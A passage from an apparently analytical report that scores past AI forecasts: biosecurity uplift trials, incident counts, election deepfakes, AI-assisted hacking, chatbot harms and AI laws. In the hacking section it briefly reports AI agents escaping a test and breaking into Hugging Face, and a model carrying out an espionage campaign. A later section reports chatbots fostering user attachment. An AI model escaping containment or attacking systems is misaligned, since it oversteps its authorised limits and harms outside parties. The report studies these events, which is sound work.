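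So the error was partly in the timing. The choice of measure explains why the 2% forecast still had not come true after concern had risen elsewhere. The difference matters to politicians because Gallup's monthly figure suggests that few people put AI first, but not that voters would oppose regulating it.

Some forecasters still expect a large rise on the original measure. In Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology*, the combined estimate of 96 people for January 2028 was 11.7%, more than ten times the latest figure. Such a rise may happen if AI causes a recession or a disaster, but a similar expectation proved wrong in 2025.

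Predictions about elections are harder to grade. The Forbes writer Rob Toews predicted that AI would be one of the central issues in the 2026 US midterms, and traders in Manifold's *8. AI a central issue in the 2026 U.S. midterms* gave this a 63% chance in March. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centres were prominent in major races. But voters told Gallup that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war mattered most (Saad 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Either side could claim to be right about "one of the central issues", and the market will resolve according to the grade Toews gives his own prediction.

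### The 2026 edition

The next edition closed on 25 January 2026 and asked about test scores, revenue, uplift and public opinion. It measures public opinion with a YouGov poll, subtracting the share who think AI's drawbacks outweigh its benefits from the share who think the reverse. The last result before the survey was −11 percentage points. This measures attitudes more directly than Gallup's monthly question, but does not measure how much priority people give to AI. Manifold's *What will be the net sentiment on AI benefits vs drawbacks* explains that the organisers will declare the question ambiguous if no comparable poll takes place in the second half of 2026.

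The result will probably be more negative than −11. On Gallup's similar question, the share who saw more good than harm in AI fell from 12% to 9%, and the balance fell from −19 to −30. Traders in Manifold's market *Will American opinion of AI improve in 2026, according to Gallup?* had given a 33% chance that the share would rise to at least 13%.

Another question is how quickly METR's estimate of the longest software task AI can complete is doubling. The organisers will take the models that set records over twelve months, fit a straight line to the logarithms of their task lengths, and divide the natural logarithm of 2 by the slope. If the record grew steadily from 5 hours to 20 over a year, it would have doubled every six months. In Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders put 70% on a doubling time below four and a half months. One difficulty is that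 METR needs new, longer tasks to measure the best models accurately.

Neither answer is settled, since both questions run to 31 December 2026, but a forecast of a record score can prove too low before then, because records only rise. In her forecasts for 2026, Cotra expected a FrontierMath score of about 80% by December, and models had passed that by September. She also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $110 billion in December. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were close to that in July, so that forecast will probably prove too low as well. Her forecast that 2% of Americans will name technology as the top problem is still open, but Gallup's latest figure is 1%.

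## Forecasts about biological misuse, checked against experiments

OpenAI raised its rating of its models' biological risk in 2025, which most forecasters had thought unlikely, but the rating depended on the company's own judgement. Experiments give a firmer check on two other sets of forecasts about biology. In one set, experts expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, and in the other they greatly overestimated how much it would help untrained people in a laboratory.

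### A virology test and the risk of an epidemic

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert said 0.3%. Respondents then estimated the probability again for each of thirteen abilities, supposing that AI had that ability by early 2026. For several of these abilities, the median expert's estimate rose to about 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

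One of the abilities was matching a top team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 279 questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developer, says the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

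Most respondents expected AI to reach this level after 2030 and to gain most of the other abilities between 2030 and 2040. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a nonprofit that helped write the test, to compare AI with five teams of virologists. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the best team by April 2025. It also did better than 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties, as METR (2026) reports. The institute thinks AI had probably also reached a second threshold, on long written questions about biological threats.

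The experts' own numbers show how unlikely they thought this was. Let p be the chance that AI reaches the threshold by early 2026, and x the risk of an epidemic if it doesn't. A consistent forecaster's figures should then satisfy:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × x

Since x can't be negative, p can't be more than 20%. If x is 0.2%, p is only about 8%. Group medians don't have to fit this formula exactly, but they suggest that the typical expert considered early success on the test a remote possibility.

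By the same numbers, the news about o3 should have raised the estimated risk about fivefold, but it doesn't seem to have done so. Later in 2025 the institute asked 77 forecasters about a slightly broader event, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage, and the median was again 0.3%. The two samples differed, so the forecasters weren't necessarily inconsistent. But respondents asked about an AI that could match a team of virologists may have imagined something more capable in general than o3 turned out to be.

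The experts were more optimistic about precautions. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also kept their best models closed and made the safeguards hard to bypass, and the law required companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

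Success on a written test doesn't establish that AI can help a beginner do physical work. In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran an experiment to test whether AI can provide that help, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models, which included o3, ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

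All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were assigned to groups. They then worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they represent skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was the share of each group that completed all three. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

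The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome before anyone knew it. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare these forecasts with the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The table also includes the success rates that Hong's team assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

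| Source of estimate | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The superforecasters were the most accurate, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The groups were small, so this ranking is suggestive but not conclusive. When the institute repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the same order appeared more than three-quarters of the time. The no-change baseline, here a forecast that AI would make no difference, was more accurate than all three groups.

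Chance could explain the error for the internet-only group, since a true success rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time. It can't plausibly explain the error for the other group. At a true rate of 27%, four or fewer successes among 77 people would occur in about one in a million trials, and even at the superforecasters' 16%, in only about one in 300.

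The forecasts of how much AI would multiply success were less clearly wrong. The overall medians imply a factor of about 2.25. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a factor of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35, which just includes the forecasters' 2.25. The virologists' medians imply a factor of 1.33, almost exactly the model's estimate, so they may have understood the effect of AI quite well but badly underestimated how hard the work is for a beginner.

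Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

Parry and colleagues also report that the median forecaster would put the outbreak risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it. A fivefold advantage in the laboratory would only roughly double the estimated risk. This is reasonable, because an outbreak also depends on whether anyone wants to cause one and can get the materials, which the trial supplied.

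After the results, the forecasters' median prediction for actual repeats of the experiment was that 7% of novices would succeed with AI in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They may have overcorrected, since their forecast for 2030 was less than half the 27% they had expected for 2025.

### Why the test and the trial gave different answers

In April 2025, o3 matched a top team of virologists on a written test. A few months later, novices who could consult o3 did no better overall than novices with a search engine.

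The test and the trial measure different things. In the test, an expert has already identified the problem and described it in the right terms, so the model only has to answer. In the trial, a beginner in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, describe it, judge whether the model's answer makes sense and carry it out by hand. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of participants with AI never uploaded an image to it. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do a delicate task teaches more than reading about it. Over the eight weeks, participants with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

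The main measure was also demanding, since a person who failed any one of the three tasks failed overall. On the separate tasks, the results look somewhat better for AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
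| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring genetic material | 7% | 10% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants, though the difference for growing cells came close. People with AI also tended to get further in each task. So few people finished all three core tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not have a very large effect in mid-2025, but weak evidence that it had no effect.

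Early commentators disagreed about the cause. Some thought the trial confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only through practice. Others thought the models weren't good enough yet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, went through the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. Their November 2026 paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, supported the second explanation, at least for DNA assembly.

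According to the notebooks, only 29 people in the AI group used a workable plan in their last attempt at this task. In the original records, 56 appeared to have chosen the right materials. Twelve completed the task, so the success rate was up to 41% among those with a workable plan, compared with 21% under the original count. This suggests that the practical work was less of an obstacle than it first seemed. People could do the planning entirely at a computer, and the models often gave wrong advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

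A repeat with newer models would probably find more uplift, though it is hard to guess how much. The reanalysis covers only one task, and people given better advice may just get stuck at the next step. The internet-only group, which had no AI to mislead it, did only slightly better at assembling DNA than the group with AI.

AI already helped novices a lot on written and computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI, and novices with AI did better than those experts on three of the four.

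The comparison with experts is a little unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. More importantly, AI working alone often did better than the novices who used it. Many participants would have scored higher by copying the model's answers, so the study measures the models' knowledge at least as much as what people can do with it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares this study with the laboratory trial, concludes that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work.

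The two results are therefore compatible. Forecasters expected AI to become good at answering biology questions later than it did, and expected it to help beginners with laboratory work sooner than it did. Some of them probably made both errors for the same reason, if they assumed that an AI able to match expert virologists could also turn a beginner into a competent laboratory worker. That assumption would lead them to expect a high score to take a long time, and to expect a lot from any model that achieved it.

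Other laboratory evidence is more worrying. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* presents two years of research by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute's internal studies found that novices with AI could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks, and that models were much more helpful than experts with doctorates in working out why experiments had failed. These findings do not directly contradict Hong's result, since some novices in that trial also succeeded, with and without AI.

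In a post, METR argues for repeating large trials about twice a year. The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, and the companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The post's author also worked on the trial and so has an interest in more of them, but the argument is sound, because written tests can no longer rule out danger when models outscore experts on most of them. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. Nobody can score the forecast of 7% for 2026 until someone runs such a trial.

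### The epidemic probabilities remain untested

These experiments test the steps behind the forecasts of an epidemic, but not the forecasts themselves. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) discusses how far current measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. The trial came closer to such an estimate than a written test does, but it covered separate tasks and provided participants with a laboratory. It also studied only beginners, and AI may be more dangerous when used by people with some training.

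The outcome in 2028 will not do much either to show whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. A year without an epidemic is only about 1.01 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one, and it would take roughly 250 such years to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1, assuming the risk stayed constant.

An epidemic would be stronger evidence because it is five times as likely under the higher figure, but it might not be evidence about AI. The later survey counted accidental laboratory leaks as well as deliberate releases, and investigators may never agree on where an outbreak began, just as they have long disputed the origin of Covid-19.

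Precautions make these forecasts even harder to judge, as they do with other warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2023 about AI-assisted biological attacks, and the company strengthened its safeguards in 2025. But there is some reason to doubt that safeguards were working well at the time of Zhang's study, because 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed from the models.

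## Predictions of incidents, election deepfakes and AI-assisted hacking

Epidemics are rare, but AI systems cause smaller harms all the time, and several organisations count them. Predictions about those harms should therefore be easier to score. The main difficulty is that nearly all the counts come from news reports, so a total can rise because AI does more harm, because more people use it, or because journalists pay it more attention.

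### What the incident counts measure

The AI Incident Database is an open collection of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Editors review each submission and group reports of the same event into one incident. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical review, the yearly total stayed under 100 until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The security company RockCyber quotes a 56.4% increase from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023. The total rose by almost the same percentage in 2025, 55%.

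The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a second monitor, which uses software to find incidents in news stories in many languages. It averaged 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026, a rate of about 3,900 a year, which is more than ten times the database's total for 2025. Both counts have risen steeply, so the trend doesn't come from one team's habits, but the totals depend heavily on the method.

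Neither count measures severity. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that experts discussed what makes an incident "serious" during 2024 but did not agree on a standard. Its examples of notable incidents include a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and the use of AI in American prisons to monitor inmates' calls. Each of these counts as one incident, and so would a near miss.

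A simple identity shows why the total is hard to interpret:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose, using invented numbers, that use of AI doubled in 2025 and the share of harms that reached the database rose by a fifth. The 55% increase would then mean that total harm rose by about 30%, while harm per use fell by about 35%. Nobody has good estimates of the real numbers. An official deciding how many investigators to hire would care about total harm, and someone asking whether the technology is getting safer would care about harm per use.

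Surveys of businesses avoid the problem of press attention, though they depend on companies noticing incidents and admitting to them. In a survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests more harm in the same proportion of companies, which is a less dramatic change than the database shows. However, the survey leaves out fraud against people at home.

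### A projection of 6 to 11 times more incidents

The team that won a forecasting hackathon used the database to project that the number of incidents a year would be 6 to 11 times higher by 2030. They used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of events, with a bend in the trend around 2021, when the numbers began to climb. In simplified form:

ln E(Nₜ) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − 2021)

Here E(Nₜ) is the expected number of incidents in year t. It grows by a factor of e^b each year before 2021 and by e^(b+c) afterwards. The team gave recent years extra weight and used a second model to divide the total among seven areas of risk. They ran many simulations with slightly different assumptions to produce ranges.

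To test the method, they trained it on earlier years and compared its forecasts for 2022 to 2024 with the real totals. The method didn't beat a simple baseline every year, but it did much better than the baseline in 2024. The baseline was weak because it just continued the recent average, which is bound to fall behind when numbers are growing. They also used the errors from this test to adjust the model's ranges, so the test can't confirm that those ranges are right.

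A six- to eleven-fold rise from the 2025 total by 2030 requires growth of 43% to 62% a year. The database's annual count has recently grown by about 55% a year. At that rate, it would reach about 3,300 incidents in 2030, nine times the 2025 figure, so the projection looks reasonable so far. But the team already had data for part of 2025, so 2026 is the first full year they predicted without any data for it. Steady growth within the projected range would put the 2026 total at roughly 520 to 585 incidents. Editors keep adding cases to past years, so a grader should also set a date for reading the total.

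The longer projection is more doubtful. It assumes that incidents keep multiplying, although the team acknowledge that growth should level off once most people who want AI are using it. Poisson regression also assumes that incidents are independent, but one successful scam attracts imitators, so totals will vary more than the model implies. The team also point out that one person compiled about half of the database's reports. If that person stopped, the count could fall in a year when harm increased.

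The team expected the fastest growth in malicious misuse, misinformation and failures of system safety. MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which runs up to 2024, shows that the proportion of incidents that people caused intentionally had risen every year since 2021. This fits the forecast about misuse but is hardly independent support, because the team trained their model on the same incidents with MIT's labels.

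### Election deepfakes came later than the warnings

In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk over the next two years. It said AI was amplifying distorted information that "could destabilize societies". The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) says the American presidential vote that year "was supposed to be the 'first AI election'", in which voters would face a flood of deepfakes.

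These warnings had no thresholds, so nobody can mark them as hits or misses. A grader can still ask whether deepfakes were common, whether they deceived people and whether they changed any election results.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, reports that 39 of the cases involved no intent to deceive. One candidate with laryngitis, for instance, openly used a clone of his own voice to read out messages he had typed. For the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each.

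People also had simpler ways to mislead voters. The News Literacy Project, which tracked false claims about the US election, found "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content. One example was a recording of Kamala Harris slowed down to make her sound drunk. PolitiFact, a fact-checking site, quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the campaign's last weeks, which were about immigrants eating pets and the government's response to hurricanes.

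Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, which is the hard part. They add that people mostly accept false claims that fit what they already believe, so extra fakes would compete for the attention of the same committed partisans rather than persuade anyone else. They point to similar fears in 2019, when OpenAI held back GPT-2; before the 2020 US election; and in 2023, when Meta released its LLaMA model.

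Their review has weaknesses as a test of the warnings. They had predicted in earlier essays that AI would not cause a misinformation crisis, so they were in effect grading their own prediction. They also relied on known cases, and acknowledge that WIRED's list may have many gaps (a similar list from the German Marshall Fund, which started in September 2023, had 133 entries). Comparing the cost of single items may also understate the change. According to PolitiFact, the fake call in which President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote took 20 minutes and $1 to make. The saving matters little for one recording, but a thousand different recordings would cost $1,000 instead of perhaps $300,000. Kapoor and Narayanan could answer that someone would still have to get all thousand recordings to voters.

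Some harm would not show up in any list of fakes. Kapoor and Narayanan mention the "liar's dividend", which lets politicians dismiss a genuine embarrassing recording as AI-generated, even if no one has made a deepfake. PolitiFact quotes a researcher who thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus". That would be damaging even if no one changed their vote, and a count of the false claims people came to believe would not include it.

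Fear of the consequences may also explain why so few people used deceptive deepfakes. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers, political consultants and other creators tend to make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, because they want to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The low numbers of 2024 would probably last if production and distribution were the only limits, but they could rise quickly if creators had been holding back out of fear and then saw others escape punishment.

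The use of AI-generated political ads rose quickly in the 2026 midterm elections. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that campaigns and other groups spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting these ads as in the 2024 cycle, which implies they spent less than about $62,000 in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. By October, the news site Axios had published a story headlined *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026).

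An ad from the campaign of Ken Paxton, a Republican running for the Senate in Texas, showed his opponent James Talarico apparently rewriting the Book of Genesis. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reports that the words came from real remarks by Talarico and that a notice 20 seconds in disclosed the use of AI. But Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, found that many ads had no disclosure, because the rules vary by state.

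Spending on AI-generated ads was large compared with 2024, but it made up less than 2% of all campaign advertising, based on the estimate of more than $10 billion that Dale Leal gives.

There is little sign that deepfakes decided any election. Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes heavy Republican losses, although Republicans had used the technology far more. But a party can lose badly for other reasons and still have gained a few votes from its ads. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't see the ads. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) still lists the technology's effectiveness among the unanswered questions.

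Foreign deception also continued. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an operation that OpenAI stopped, in which Iranians used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. This counts against the argument that AI doesn't help with distribution, because the articles were good enough for real editors to accept, which gave the operatives free distribution. Nobody has shown how many people read the stories or believed them.

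The 2024 warnings were right that deepfakes would become a normal part of politics, but about two years early. They were less accurate about the form, since many people expected anonymous fakes and the largest known spending in 2026 came from identifiable political groups. They were least accurate about the size of the effect, which was what made them alarming. No evidence so far shows that deepfakes changed a national result in 2024 or control of Congress in 2026.

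### What researchers expected of hackers in 2018

Warnings about hacking have a longer record. In February 2018, 26 researchers, including Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a detailed account of how criminals and governments might misuse AI. They considered technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, which takes their forecasts to early 2023. They expected attacks to become more numerous and more varied unless defences improved, but stressed that their scenarios were illustrations, not definitive forecasts.

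Their central argument was that AI could lower the cost of tailored attacks. Attackers had to choose between sending crude messages to many people and researching a few victims, a method called spear phishing. Suppose a tailored message takes $50 of skilled work and fools one person in ten. Each victim then costs $500, so attackers profit only from people they can steal more than that from. If AI cuts the cost of each message to five cents, a victim costs 50 cents, and almost anyone becomes a worthwhile target.

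| Expectation in 2018 | What happened | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use synthetic speech to impersonate people | Thieves reportedly used a cloned voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019 | Right, within five years |
| Attackers eventually pose as someone else in a video chat | An employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million in early 2024 after a call with fake colleagues | Right, about a year after the period ended |
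| AI picks targets, avoids detection and adapts to defenders | Anthropic's model carried out most of the espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025 | Largely right, more than two years after the period ended |
| Criminals release malware that keeps gaining new AI-found attacks and infects hundreds of millions of devices | No known attack of this kind and size | Not so far |

The argument that AI would lower the cost of attacks has held up well. In one 2025 incident that Stanford HAI describes, criminals used fake videos of the Chinese actor Jin Dong to persuade fans, mostly older women, that they were in a private relationship with him. In another, criminals copied the website of Joann Fabrics, a bankrupt American retailer, to steal shoppers' card details. AI tools now let criminals clone a site in minutes, translate it and put up dozens of versions without writing any code. The victims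 were ordinary consumers, as Brundage and colleagues had expected when they wrote that attackers would become less selective.

The dates were harder to predict. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey at the Black Hat security conference in which 62% of respondents believed AI would be used for attacks within twelve months. When they wrote, they knew of no publicly documented case. How to grade the respondents is still unclear, because a victim usually can't tell whether a phishing message came from a person, a simple script or a machine-learning system. If "used for attacks" means AI carried out most of an attack, the respondents were about seven years early.

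More recent forecasters made the opposite mistake. AI Digest's respondents, for example, underestimated AI's score on Cybench. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They were given it so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It was less sure how much the model had improved at discovering flaws in practice.

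An error of seven months is small for a trend extrapolation, and much smaller than the errors of decades in some forecasts about mathematics. It matters more to defenders, because a company that takes a year to replace vulnerable equipment, and had planned to finish just in time, would be exposed for seven months.

Anthropic's restriction resembles part of a scenario from 2018, in which large companies and some governments use AI to find and repair software flaws a year or two before organised criminals adopt the same methods. Updated computers mostly resist the resulting malware, but older phones and household devices do not. Anthropic limited access to try to give defenders a similar head start. How long it lasts depends on when other developers reach the same level of capability and whether they also limit access.

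Brundage and colleagues also expected AI to make attacks harder to trace. The known cases suggest this was partly wrong, because attackers who use a company's model leave records on its servers. Anthropic could reconstruct the 2025 espionage campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and OpenAI could identify the Iranian operation. But these cases are a biased sample, because attackers who run an open model on their own computers leave no such records, and their use of AI may never become public.

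The 2018 forecasts did not cover the most widely discussed attack of 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and broke into Hugging Face. No human attacker had chosen the target, and Brundage and colleagues considered only cases in which a person or organisation sets out to undermine someone's security. They had a good reason to leave out accidents, which other researchers were already studying. However, an official who planned only for criminals and hostile states would have overlooked a lab's own test as a possible source of an attack.

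No AI-run attack has yet come close in size to the 2018 malware scenario, in which tens of millions of people each pay a €300 ransom. But the warning applied only if defences were poor, and companies have spent heavily on better ones.

### Chatbots and users in distress

Chatbots can also harm people who turn to them for company or advice. In August 2025 the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. Two months later OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With some 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people.

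Few of the forecasters whose records can be checked asked about this. Neither the State of AI Report's eleven graded safety and policy predictions nor AI Digest's eleven questions for 2025 covered it, though the scenario AI 2027 included a prediction about extreme chatbot behaviour. Safety testing had a similar gap. Stanford HAI finds that most AI safety frameworks cover risks such as false or toxic answers but not harms from an ongoing relationship with a chatbot.

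Researchers have studied such relationships. An analysis of more than 35,000 excerpts from conversations with Replika, a companion app, identified six kinds of harm, including self-inflicted harm and verbal abuse, according to Stanford HAI. Users had shared the excerpts in an online community and probably chose their most striking conversations, so the analysis can't show how common these harms are. In a test called INTIMA, researchers gave four models 368 prompts of the kind a lonely or attached user might write. The models encouraged attachment, for example by acting human or agreeing when they shouldn't, more often than they set limits or directed the user to other people.

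Forecasters may have missed this harm because they usually start from what a new model will be able to do, such as design a virus or break into a network. A chatbot that has many users and tends to agree with them can leave vulnerable people worse off without any such ability. Both conditions were easier to foresee than a score on a hacking test.

The size of the harm is still uncertain. Many of the million people in OpenAI's estimate would have been in distress anyway, and some may have found the conversations helpful. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare similar people with and without access to a chatbot over time, which raises ethical problems if they suspect the chatbot is dangerous.

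## Predictions about laws, regulators and international agreements

Predictions about laws should be easier to score than predictions about most harms, because a statute has an official text and a date. But the score often depends on details, such as whether a law counts when it passes or only when its duties take effect. Governments can also restrict AI without passing a law.

### What governments had done by December 2026

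The European Union went furthest with its AI Act, which places stricter duties on riskier systems. The Act received final approval on 21 May 2024 and entered into force that August. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, a deadline Roccia called "clunky and uncertain" in *A view from Brussels*. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

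The US Congress passed no binding law on frontier models. Only one of the selected AI bills that the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed in January had been enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which bans publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as elusive. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reported that none of the three main proposals had become law by 4 December.

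On 2 June 2026 President Trump acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He directed officials to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking ability. Developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Under one clause, nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence.

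Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally limit what may be sold or sent abroad, to order Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. The company restored them on 1 July. According to RANE (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted.

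Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls the result a licensing system in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, notes that the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it.

Internationally, the AI summits held since 2023 have led to declarations and voluntary commitments, but no binding rules.

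### The 2023 workshop

In spring 2023 Metaculus held a two-day workshop with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had just called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part. Aldred (2023) gives their median forecasts in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*, but warns that only five or six people on average answered each question.

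Eight of the forecasts about politics and labs can now be scored, assuming that "by 2027" means before 2027 begins and that nothing changes in the last weeks of 2026.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US requires companies to report large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, October 2023, but repealed in January 2025 | 0.72 |
| US limits the computing power used for training by 2027 | 15% | No | 0.02 |
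| US restricts APIs to stop language models from calling themselves by 2027 | 7% | No | 0.00 |
| US does this and also bans the open release of powerful models by 2027 | 5% | No | 0.00 |
| US president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 8.5% | No | 0.01 |
| Chinese president publicly opposes an AI race by 2025 | 5% | No | 0.00 |
| Both candidates meaningfully discuss AI in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No, only Kamala Harris mentioned it, briefly | 0.16 |
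| Three of the largest labs jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027 | 50% | No, on a strict reading | 0.25 |

(An API is the interface through which other software uses a model.)

The workshop's Brier score is 0.147, slightly worse than the no-change baseline's 0.125. All of the baseline's error, and most of the workshop's, comes from the question about reporting. Less than six months after the workshop, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above a set size. Trump repealed the order on his first day in office, according to Lawfare. If the question was whether a reporting duty would still exist at the start of 2026, the answer is no, and the workshop's score improves to 0.059 and the baseline's to a perfect 0.

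The answer to the question about labs is also debatable. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if this became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune later reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours. But the question requires three companies, and endorsing the statement did not commit either company to slowing development.

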